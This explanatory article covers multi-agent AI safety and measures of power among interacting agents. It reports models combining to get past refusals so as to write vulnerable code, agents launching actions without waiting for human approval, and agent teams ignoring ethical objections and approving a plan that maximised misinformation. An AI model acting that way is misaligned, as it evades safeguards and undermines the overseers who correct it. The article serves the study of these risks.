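# Multi-agent safety and the distribution of power among interacting AI systems

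## Agents, shared environments and why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Multi-agent safety is the study of harms that arise when several AI systems act in the same environment and each one's results depend on what the others do. In an early and harmless case on Amazon's marketplace in 2011, two simple programs were pricing the same biology textbook, each by reacting to the other's latest price. Eventually both prices reached $24 million. Neither seller can have wanted that, but each program had followed its rule correctly, and the problem came from how the two rules interacted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey, mentions the episode in a footnote. Its other cases include a stock market crash and a missile system that shot down a friendly plane.

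The pricing programs could do only one thing, whereas the agents discussed here are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, often through software tools such as a browser or a payment account. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another's results form a multi-agent system. A company can build one on purpose, with one agent handing out work to a dozen others. One can also form by accident when thousands of people send their shopping agents to the same shops.

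Agents in these systems rarely stand on an equal footing. One has permissions or information that another lacks, and so has more power: more ability to bring about outcomes, or to change what others can obtain. (Researchers have formal measures of this, but the everyday sense is enough to begin with.)

### How sensible choices add up to a bad result

Game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choice, explains how a group can do badly even when no one is malicious or makes a mistake. An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the most, taking the other agents' choices as fixed. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each agent's choice is a best response to all the others, so no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for the group.

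Hammond and colleagues suggest the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Suppose two assistants, A and B, serve two users on the same busy evening. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and the first number in each cell is A's.

| | B books one table | B books everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **A books one table** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
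| **A books everywhere** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B books one table, A gets 4 by booking everywhere and 3 by holding back. If B books everywhere, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by holding back. Booking everywhere is therefore A's best response in both cases, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. Making the assistants more loyal or more capable would not solve the problem, because both already serve their users faithfully.

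The table can also give us a first idea of what unequal power does. If only A's software can book everywhere, A takes 4 and B's user is left with 1. The total is 5, compared with 4 when both agents grab. Less is wasted, but B's user does worse than when both grab, so inequality has mostly shifted the problem onto one party.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

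Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. In one of the survey's own experiments, a model trained on American driving rules pulled right for an ambulance while a model trained on Indian rules pulled left, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Conflict is failure among agents with different goals. It covers any outcome that some agents could improve on without making another worse off, so it includes an overfished lake as well as a war. Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders or undermines the system's purpose. After German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

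Miscoordination should fade as AI agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion come from incentives, and more capable agents may act on those incentives more effectively.

The survey adds seven risk factors, conditions that can bring on any of these failures. One is information asymmetry, where one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other doesn't, like the seller of a used car. Two others have a lot to do with unequal power. The first, commitment and trust, is about whether agents can bind themselves to a course of action and be believed. That ability makes cooperation possible, but it also makes threats credible, and it generally strengthens whoever has it. The second, network effects, covers changes in the whole system that result from who connects to whom. For example, everything else may come to depend on a few agents, or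 on the few underlying models that most agents run on.

The remaining four can arise even among perfect equals. Selection pressures are forces in training or the market that favour, say, deceptive agents over honest ones. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops between agents that keep adapting to each other, as with the textbook prices. Emergent agency means that a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has. Multi-agent security covers attacks that are possible only with many agents, such as a malicious instruction that each infected agent passes on to the next.

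The Cooperative AI Foundation's notice *New Report*, which announced this taxonomy in February 2025, stated that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by the foundation's research strategist (Anderson, 2026), drew on three prominent real cases in which groups of agents were central.

### Why safety does not carry over from members to group

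Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. They hope that safety is compositional, meaning that a group of safe agents is also safe as a group. Anderson argues that it often isn't, because a group can lack properties that all its members share and have properties that none of them has.

The easiest case to see is when models can do more harm together than alone. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others with two models, a capable one that refused harmful requests and a weaker one without working safeguards. Asked to produce vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters gave the hard but innocent-looking parts of the task to the capable model and the openly harmful parts to the weak one, the models succeeded 43% of the time, a risk that testing either model alone would have missed.

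Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to accept correction, including being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason why an agent might be corrigible in its own interest. The agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It doesn't know whether its action would help or harm the human, but the human does. If the agent waits, the human allows a helpful action and blocks a harmful one, so waiting is at least as good as acting.

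In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether this still holds with a second agent. In their model the human makes mistakes, approving an action of value *u* with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where a larger β means a more error-prone human. The agent's belief about *u* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent prefers waiting to either acting or switching off when |μ| is below σ²/(2β). The range of expected values over which it defers therefore widens as it becomes less certain of the action's value and narrows as the human becomes more error-prone. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent defers when it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5.

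An agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when the other agent is off. A group is corrigible if all agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no agent strictly prefers not to wait in any equilibrium.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two with a cyber crisis. Two nations' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for their governments, each gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Either system on its own would wait. Together they have two equilibria, both waiting and both acting, and a system that expects its rival to act will act too. This is a coordination problem and not a social dilemma in the strict sense, so a believable assurance from each side would be enough to get both to 6, whereas no assurance would help in the restaurant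 example.

The published version has a harsher example. Two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a human marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them. Each agent's expected payoffs, by its own forecast, are as follows (scrapping the campaign is never the best choice, so the table leaves it out):

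| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting (bottom right), agent 1, which has the smaller share of the budget, launches first, because it does slightly better by launching without approval, 0.41 against 0.39. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, 0.10 against 0.03, and agent 1 has no reason to return to waiting. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, and each agent is worse off there, by its own forecast, than if both had waited.

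This result is uncomfortable because the agents' goals do not conflict. Both agents and the manager receive the same realised profit, and the agents disagree only in their forecasts. The problem arises because the manager can make mistakes. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, and launching removes that option. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would cost nothing.

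Agrawal and colleagues also show that individually corrigible agents do form a corrigible group, however many there are, when the value of their actions together is the sum of the separate values. Otherwise, the difference an agent's own action makes to the joint result when the other agent acts has to meet the single-agent condition. In the advertising case, agent 1's launch contributes 0.4 times the gap between the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects this contribution to be worth 0.384, but given the variance, the limit for deferring is only 0.16.

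By the same arithmetic, both agents launching is an equilibrium (though not always the only one) for any forecast above 0.3. The failure therefore covers a fair range of agents that would defer if alone, not just those close to the individual limit of 0.5, like the 0.48 in the example. The set-up has more serious limits. The model has one overseer and agents that choose simultaneously without talking to each other, while real agents can often talk. It is also a mathematical model of agents that maximise expected value, and language models may not behave that way.

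### Organisations of agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, ran an experiment on actual language models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same tasks to a single model and to a team of agents running on that model, with roles such as manager, specialist and intern. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a consultancy proposal, each modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had punished. One task was to advise a regional bank on raising its profits, based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender whose discriminatory lending led to a settlement of several hundred million dollars. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender whose most-viewed articles tended to be false, and a hospital system that had to balance the cost of treatment against missed cases of sepsis.

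With Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, the teams scored higher than the single agent on business goals but lower on ethics. Another language model graded ethics as adherence to the principles Anthropic publishes for its models, using a scale from 1 to 7 for the consultancy tasks. The single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher, or 2.27 points higher when outright refusals, which received perfect marks, were excluded. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also found the teams' work less ethical, with averages of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic grader's scores were further apart, at 0.42 and 0.85.

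The transcripts suggest two mechanisms. First, managers split the work into narrow tasks, and ethical limits were lost when nobody wrote them into a task. An agent with a whole role to fill would raise concerns, while an agent asked only for financial projections just produced them. Second, agents did not act on objections. In the consultancy, agents absorbed in their own sub-tasks ignored emails that raised ethical problems and then stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news project, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had built a more balanced ranking itself. Reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work.

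Some of the gap in the software results may reflect better search rather than worse ethics. The researchers designed those tasks so that doing better on the business measure tends to mean doing worse on the ethical one, and teams tried a wider variety of approaches. A team that searches more widely for cheap sepsis policies will also find the ones that miss more patients.

The ethics gap between single agents and teams varies with the model and the task. When Shen and colleagues repeated the work with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so teams stayed 0.142 behind. OpenAI's GPT models showed a gap in only a few scenarios, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini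 had trouble even sending emails in the right format. Training the individual agents better therefore sometimes fixes the group, but a developer can't tell whether it has without testing the group.

The agents in one of these teams all ran on the same model but had very unequal influence. The manager decided how much of the problem each of the others saw, and the agents that controlled the flow of email decided whose objections reached the final proposal. That kind of power comes from authority and information. Power can also come from what rules or software allow an agent to do, as with the only assistant that could book everywhere, or from greater ability, as when a stronger negotiator faces a weaker one. The last source is numbers, which matter more for software than for people because anyone who can pay for the computing can run another thousand copies.

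## How an agent's power over others is measured

Sources of power such as authority, information and numbers are measured in different units. To compare them, researchers look at which outcomes an agent can reach and how much it can change the outcomes others can reach.

In a simple hypothetical case, agent A controls the only door to a room. Agent B has one of four equally likely goals, each worth 1 to it, and three of the four require something in the room. If A opens the door, B can achieve whichever goal it has, so its average attainable value is 1. If A keeps the door shut, B can achieve only the goal that doesn't require the room, so the average drops to 0.25. The difference, 0.75, is A's average adversarial power over B, meaning how much A could lower B's average attainable value by acting against it.

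### Average attainable value

B's average is a simple version of POWER, a measure that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined for a single agent. (The capitals set it apart from the everyday word.) Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function *R* gives every state a number for how well it serves some goal, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Let *V*(*s*) be the most an agent can expect to collect from state *s* onward if it plays perfectly for *R*. Then

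POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where E is the average over a chosen spread of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a long sum of future rewards into a weighted average per step, so the figure doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With five states to choose from, the average is 5/6, so each extra option increases POWER, but by less than the one before.

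The result depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues address this by taking any distribution of goals and reassigning the rewards among the states in every possible way. If one state offers a copy of another's options plus additional ones, it has more POWER than the other in at least as many of these reassigned versions as it has less. This is a fair test when nothing is known about an agent's goals, but it is less informative about an agent built for a particular task, such as booking restaurants.

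The formula also assumes perfect play. Anyone choosing a lottery ticket could in principle choose the winning one, so under the formula a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which replaces perfect play with the best strategy the agent knows. Their example has five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding two particular actions among an astronomical number of useless ones. With the same random rewards as before, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that has found the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that knows about all five scores 5/6. The agent's permissions are the same in all three cases, so this version counts knowledge and skill as power.

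POWER describes one agent, and any others are just part of its environment. Turner and colleagues conceded that they did not yet understand formally when an agent that seeks POWER takes it away from others. (Adding up power across a population is a further step, which *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes for humans.)

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

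Stavrianos, in a research project that Turner supervised, extended POWER to games with several players. Each player receives a goal at random, and then all of them act at once. For player *i*,

POWER(*i*) = E[max over *a* of *f*(*t*, *a*)]

where *t* is the player's goal, *a* is its action, and *f* is the reward it can expect given the strategies the others are following. E is now the average over the player's possible goals. So B's POWER is 1 against an A that opens the door and 0.25 against an A that doesn't.

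The main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total *c*. Stavrianos proved that in these games the players' POWERs add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only in a Nash equilibrium.

A coin game shows why. Two agents each choose heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the choices match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing, so *c* is 1. Suppose both always choose heads. The first agent wins every round and has a POWER of 1. The second loses every round, but it could win every round by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1 and the total is 2. The total exceeds *c* because the second agent's mistake raises the first agent's POWER without lowering its own. If both choose at random with even odds, neither can average more than 0.5 by changing strategy, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the total is 1.

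If agents' rewards are strictly opposed and everyone already plays a best response, any change in the rules that keeps both conditions and the same total can therefore only move POWER around, so one agent's gain must be another's loss. Stavrianos concluded that power gets scarcer as agents get smarter. Unlike two perfect chess players, two beginners may each have the power to beat the other.

Oddly, total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly. An agent that improves its own play doesn't gain POWER, since the measure already assumes its best reply. The improvement only lowers its opponents' POWER, because they have fewer mistakes to exploit. POWER measures opportunity and is a poor guide to who is actually winning.

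At the other extreme, all players have identical rewards, so they have no conflict. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats identical and opposed rewards as the two limiting cases of a general link between shared incentives and scarcity. Stavrianos suspected that with identical rewards each player has the POWER it would have in its best case. But that can't hold in every equilibrium. If two agents each get 2 for meeting at one place, 1 for meeting at another and nothing for missing each other, an agent whose partner always goes to the worse place can get only 1.

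Most agents have goals that are neither identical nor opposed. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this case with two simulated agents in a maze of 31 cells. Agent H represented a human, and agent A represented an AI that learns much faster. H first learned the best strategy for each of many reward functions. The researchers then froze those strategies and trained A against them. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, but the two sets of rewards were statistically unrelated.

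The researchers computed both agents' POWER for every combination of positions. Positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The correlation was −0.54 when the agents cared almost only about the next few steps (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 when they looked far ahead (γ = 0.99). The researchers also varied how alike the goals were on a smaller grid. Agents with unrelated goals still conflicted there, and the conflict disappeared only once their rewards had a positive correlation of about 0.2.

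Next the researchers forbade the agents from standing in the same cell. For short-sighted agents the correlation rose to −0.45, because standing next to each other now restricted both agents, and both did better by keeping apart. For far-sighted agents it fell to −0.45. A had its highest POWER when H stood in a dead-end corridor that A was close enough to block, much as in the door example, although nobody had built a door into this environment. The advantage of blocking appeared fairly abruptly, somewhere above γ = 0.9, as the researchers raised the discount rate.

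The set-up favours A because H never reacts. H's POWER in these runs is what its old strategies achieve after A arrives, which may be well below the best H could achieve. The conflict might be milder if the human adapted.

Turner later added a warning to Stavrianos's write-up that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as an AI's goals, because reward in training mostly adjusts the system and need not become something the system wants. This does little to weaken POWER as a measure, since POWER averages over hypothetical goals anyway. It matters more for anyone who uses the theorems to predict what a trained system will do.

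### Comparing sets of options

Averages can be avoided altogether by comparing options directly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's position as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow gives a lottery, that is, a probability for every outcome. Write *L*(*t*) for the set of all lotteries available in position *t*. Then *t* confers at least as much power as *t*′ if

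*L*(*t*′) ⊆ *L*(*t*)

and strictly more if *L*(*t*) also contains a lottery that *L*(*t*′) lacks. With the door open, B can do everything it could do with the door shut and more, so it has more power, whatever its goals are and however likely each one is. Free information fits the same pattern, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned and so never loses a lottery by learning it.

But most actions close off some possibilities and open others, so neither set contains the other. Tarsney considers three looser or stricter variants of the condition and works out how each affects the choices of an agent whose goal is random.

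| Version | When one position confers more power | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Its lotteries include all of the other's, and more | More likely to pick it |
| Interiority | Its lotteries extend beyond the other's in every direction | Practically certain to pick it |
| Permuted inclusion | As inclusion, after swapping the labels on outcomes | At least as likely to pick it |
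| Permuted interiority | As interiority, after swapping the labels on outcomes | More likely to pick it |

Even the loosest version leaves many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could serve the same purpose. Which of two positions is more powerful can depend on the agent in it, as an example with four possible outcomes shows. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 does better in the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better in the second, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

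Averaging over goals hides this problem. If the worth of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, both positions have the same average attainable value, 0.6. A different distribution of goals could favor either position. POWER can therefore rank every pair of positions only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

Under this definition, people don't necessarily have to compete for power. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so meek that they would go along with anyone who asked for something else. Each of them has absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The definition therefore ranks each of them equal to a dictator, even though they depend entirely on the others' good nature and a dictator doesn't. Once agents want different things and stop deferring to each other, one can get its way only if the others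 can't prevent it.

Having fewer options can even be an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has fewer options, and so less power by inclusion, but the other driver now has to swerve. Much bargaining power comes from this sort of commitment. Multi-agent POWER also fails to capture it, because it holds the other player's strategy fixed.

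### The damage one agent can do in one step

These measures start from what an agent can obtain for itself. To measure power over somebody else, Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, look at the victim's reward. They define the one-step adversarial power of agent *j* over agent *i* as

power of *j* over *i* = (*r* + *U*) − min over *a* of (*r*ₐ + *U*ₐ)

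*r* is *i*'s immediate reward if *j* behaves as usual, and *U* is the reward *i* can expect after that. *r*ₐ and *U*ₐ are the same quantities if *j* takes action *a* for one step and then returns to its usual behaviour. The minimum corresponds to the action that hurts *i* most. Li and Dennis wanted a measure they could compute during training, so that agents could learn to limit one another's power.

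With the door, the difference is 1 for the three goals that need the room and 0 for the fourth, so the average is 0.75. This assumes B has only one chance to go in. If A shuts the door for a single step and then reopens it, B is only delayed. With γ at 0.99, a goal worth 1 is still worth 0.99 a step later, so A's average power drops to 0.0075. If A can jam the lock permanently in one step, its average power is 0.75 again. The measure therefore detects irreversible sabotage well, but it can badly understate the power of an agent that could keep up a blockade for a thousand steps.

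Adversarial power also depends on how *j* behaves now. If A already keeps the door shut, it can't make things worse for B, so its adversarial power is zero. An agent with a low score may be harmless, or it may already be doing as much harm as it can.

Li and Dennis give a related example in which player 2 can lose 10, 9 or 8, depending on its own choice. Player 1's actions don't change those losses, so player 1 has no power over player 2. Li and Dennis reason that harm is inevitable if it follows from every available action, and they compare the puzzle to the difficulty of defining blame. This reasoning makes sense for judging what player 1 gets to decide, but someone deciding whether to admit player 1 to the system needs to compare what happens with and without it.

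A player's own choices also affect how much power others have over it. In another of their games, two players who both take a risky option get 3 each, but either could cut the other's reward to 0. A safe option gives a player 2 whatever the other does. A player who takes the safe option gives up 1 in reward but reduces its opponent's power over it from 3 to 0.

The definition covers only one potential attacker at a time, so it misses what agents could do together. Suppose the room has a second door, and agent C controls it. Neither A nor C alone can keep B out, so each has zero power over B. If they act together, their power over B is 0.75.

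### Votes and coalitions

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who proposed it in 1965, does take combinations into account. It applies wherever a group decides by vote, as a team of agents may do when its members disagree about an answer. An agent is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. If *c*(*i*) is the number of winning coalitions to which agent *i* is critical, then

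Banzhaf share of *i* = *c*(*i*) / (sum of *c*(*j*) over all agents *j*)

Suppose agents P, Q and R have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Three coalitions can win: P with Q, P with R, and all three together. P is critical to all three coalitions. Q is critical only to the first and R only to the second, because when all three agents agree, the proposal still passes if either Q or R drops out. P is therefore critical three times and Q and R once each, which gives P 60 per cent of the power and Q and R 20 per cent each, even though Q has 49 votes and R has 1.

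Small changes in voting weights can have large effects on power. If Q gives P one vote, P has 51 and wins alone, so its share of power rises to 100 per cent even though the vote totals barely change.

The index gives every coalition equal weight, which assumes that agents vote independently and are each equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. This assumption is poor for AI agents that run on the same underlying model and tend to agree. If Q and R always vote alike, they form a bloc of 50 votes against P's 50, and a proposal passes only if both P and the bloc support it. P's share of power falls from 60 to 50 per cent, although each agent holds the same number of votes as before. The index also leaves out control over what is put to a vote. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others and combines their results, may write every proposal without having a vote.

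### Different scores for the same agent

An agent that can only open and shut a door has very little POWER of its own, but its power over B is 0.75. An agent with an enormous computing budget and no contact with B has a lot of POWER but no power over B. The two measures differ because POWER concerns the agent's own prospects, while power over B concerns B's.

Other disagreements are less obvious. Suppose P, Q and R vote on whether to open B's door, with the same weights as before, and B again has one chance to go in. The last two columns show each agent's average one-step adversarial power over B.

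| Agent | Votes | Banzhaf share | Power over B if all vote to open | Power over B if only Q votes to shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Q | 49 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 20% | 0 | 0.75 |

If all three vote to open, only P can shut B out by changing its vote. If Q votes to shut, P and R have exactly 51 votes between them, and R can do B as much harm as P can. R gains this power because Q's behaviour changes, without receiving any new votes or permissions.

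The four measures give different results when R changes position. R's Banzhaf share stays at 20 per cent, because the index depends only on the rules. Its adversarial power over B rises from 0 to 0.75. R also becomes more powerful by the inclusion measure, since it can now bring about either result. If R has no use for the room and doesn't care whether B gets in, its own POWER doesn't change. An overseer who ranked the agents by votes would watch Q, even though Q can't keep B out in either case.

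## What a fair or safe distribution of power could mean

None of these measures shows how much power an agent ought to have. The term "power equity" has no standard definition that would answer this question, and searching for it in multi-agent research leads to papers such as *Equitable Coordination in Multi-agent Power Systems* (2023), in which "power" means electricity. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) uses a closer term, "agentic equality", for a fair distribution of agents' capabilities, but does not specify what that would require.

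The term also covers three different things: how power is divided among agents, among the people they represent, and between people and AI systems. Suppose a firm's two equally capable agents negotiate with a customer who has no agent. Power is equal between the agents but not between the firm and the customer. If the customer gets two equally good agents, the two sides become equal as well. But if all four agents can lock their owners out of their own accounts, the firm and the customer have lost equal amounts of power to the AI systems.

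*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes that AI agents maximise a combined measure of long-term human power. The measure penalises inequality, so extra power counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Under this proposal, the distribution of power among the agents matters only through its effect on people.

### Unequal access to agents

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for the gaps in power and outcomes that can arise when people differ along three dimensions: whether they have AI agents, how good those agents are, and how many they have. They focus mostly on individuals and organisations.

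Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. An agent may be legal and on sale in a country, but many people there may lack the money, language or skills to use it. Someone who has access to a language model also needs software that lets the model plan and act as an agent, and only a few providers offer good versions of that software.

An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability, tools and disposition. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can only give advice. Access to tools may stay unequal even if intelligence gets cheaper, because the owners of payment systems and databases may still decide whose agents can connect. Whether a disposition helps depends on the job. For example, aggression can help an agent in negotiation but hurt it in customer service.

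Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. More agents can try more approaches at once, and several modest agents sometimes outperform one advanced agent, particularly if they differ in model, prompts or tools. Near-identical copies tend to repeat each other's work, so a thousand of them bring much less than a thousand times the benefit on a single hard problem. (A thousand separate errands are another matter.)

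Dependence makes all three gaps matter more. People with few alternatives are likely to rely on agents most heavily, so they are also likely to suffer most when the service is poor or stops.

Sharp and colleagues give two reasons why unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier gaps in access to technology. The first is that a person with many agents can delegate whole goals, which is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool. The second is that agents compete directly with each other. An agent can argue its owner's complaint with the recipient's agent, whereas a word processor only helps its owner write the letter.

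Neither reason is entirely new. Wealthy people have always been able to hire lawyers and negotiators, and Sharp and colleagues ask whether agents call for a stricter standard than human experts do. The argument for a stricter standard is that agents cost less and can be used in greater numbers. Someone could run a thousand agents for ten minutes, but nobody can hire a thousand lawyers for that long. Experiments have also found that weaker agents lose out to stronger ones in negotiations. Still, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether agentic inequality is more troubling than existing kinds, and points out that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

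Agents could also help people who miss out on public benefits because they cannot complete the forms. Some studies of firms found that AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff, which suggests a levelling effect. But the staff in those studies used AI as a tool, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that the result would carry over to agents that run entire workflows.

### Equality, caps, accountability and minimums

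A standard of equal power would require every agent to get the same score on some measure, so whether it is met depends on the measure chosen. In the earlier voting example, Q and R had equal Banzhaf shares although Q had 49 votes and R had 1. Equal shares of a resource don't guarantee equal results. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites research showing that fairness in allocation often conflicts with fairness in outcomes. If two agents get the same computing time but one runs twice as efficiently, that one gets twice as much done.

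A cap would allow inequality but limit what any agent can do to another. Using the adversarial power that Li and Dennis defined, a cap would require

power of *j* over *i* ≤ *c*

for every pair of agents, in every state the system can reach, where *c* is the largest loss the designer will tolerate. Because that measure covers only one attacker at a time, the designer would need a similar limit for groups.

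Another standard would match power to accountability. An agent is accountable if someone can find out what it did, demand reasons, and reverse its decision or take away its power. Accountability has no unit of measurement, so matching it to power can only mean that agents with more power should face more scrutiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a human parallel. Congress gives the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wide discretion, which need not make citizens less free as long as the bank answers for its goals and methods.

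A guaranteed minimum would ensure that each principal has an agent of at least a certain quality, but would not limit inequality above that level. Sharp and colleagues discuss a version called universal basic agency, which treats access to agents as a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for something useful to people whatever their aims. The agent would have to be good enough to make a real difference to its user, so formal access alone wouldn't suffice. But how good is good enough depends on the agents it faces. An agent that negotiates well against this year's sales agents may do badly against next year's, so the minimum would have to keep rising.

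### Non-domination

The last candidate comes from political philosophy and concerns domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) traces the idea to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. Under Pettit's 1996 definition, which *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A slave is therefore dominated even by a kind master who never interferes.

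Pettit (2024) explains this with a doorkeeper in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. Every door in front of a person may be open, but if the doorkeeper can shut them at will, the person gets through only because the doorkeeper allows it. Agent A had this kind of standby control over B in the earlier door example, and A's adversarial power of 0.75 reflects that control even while the door is open.

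But domination also depends on who controls the power. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can stop Andrea from drinking tonight, but he doesn't dominate her because he does so on her terms. A housemate who had stolen the keys would dominate her, despite having the same adversarial power as Bob that evening. Conversely, an agent that already keeps the door shut dominates B even though it has no adversarial power left.

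Philosophers disagree about what it takes to control power. The procedural view requires only that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, constrain it. The democratic view requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. If a shopping platform ranked offers by a fixed, published rule that its users had no say in, it could satisfy the procedural view but not the democratic one.

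Goodwill doesn't count as control on either view. This is awkward for AI safety, because a lot of alignment work trains agents to be well disposed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the republican remedy is to make a master "less of a master" rather than a better person. A well-disposed agent that could delete its user's accounts still has a master's power over the user. Good training makes the deletion less likely, which is valuable, but the user still depends on the training having worked.

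Groups complicate the definition of domination because some combination of other people could prevent almost anything a person might do. On a loose reading, everyone is therefore always dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a solution by the political theorist Frank Lovett, who counts a group only if it is a latent team, meaning that it has solved or is about to solve the problem of acting together. Students who dislike a professor usually aren't a latent team, because none of them can rely on the others to join in. Copies of the same AI model might be one, because each copy has some reason to expect the others to reason as it does, even if they have never exchanged a message.

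### Three test cases

Three cases illustrate the differences between the five standards. In the first, an orchestrator assigns a company's work to five subordinate agents and can stop any of them. In the second, a premium shopping agent and a free one compete for the same limited stock on behalf of two customers. In the third, three agents working for three users have full administrator rights on one server, so each can delete the other two, their files and the logs.

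| Standard | Orchestrator and subordinates | Unequal shopping agents | Three administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Cap on harm to other agents | Fails if the cap is strict | Passes if the goods at stake are minor | Fails |
| Power matched to accountability | Passes if the company can review and reverse decisions | Fails if both agents face the same scrutiny | Fails, since any agent can erase the evidence |
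| Non-domination | Passes if the company controls the orchestrator | Passes for luxuries, doubtful for necessities | Disputed |
| Minimum for each principal | Passes if the system serves the company well enough | Passes if the free agent is good enough | Fails, since any user can lose everything |

Equality is a poor guide to safety because it would rule out an ordinary chain of command but allow the server, the most dangerous of the three arrangements.

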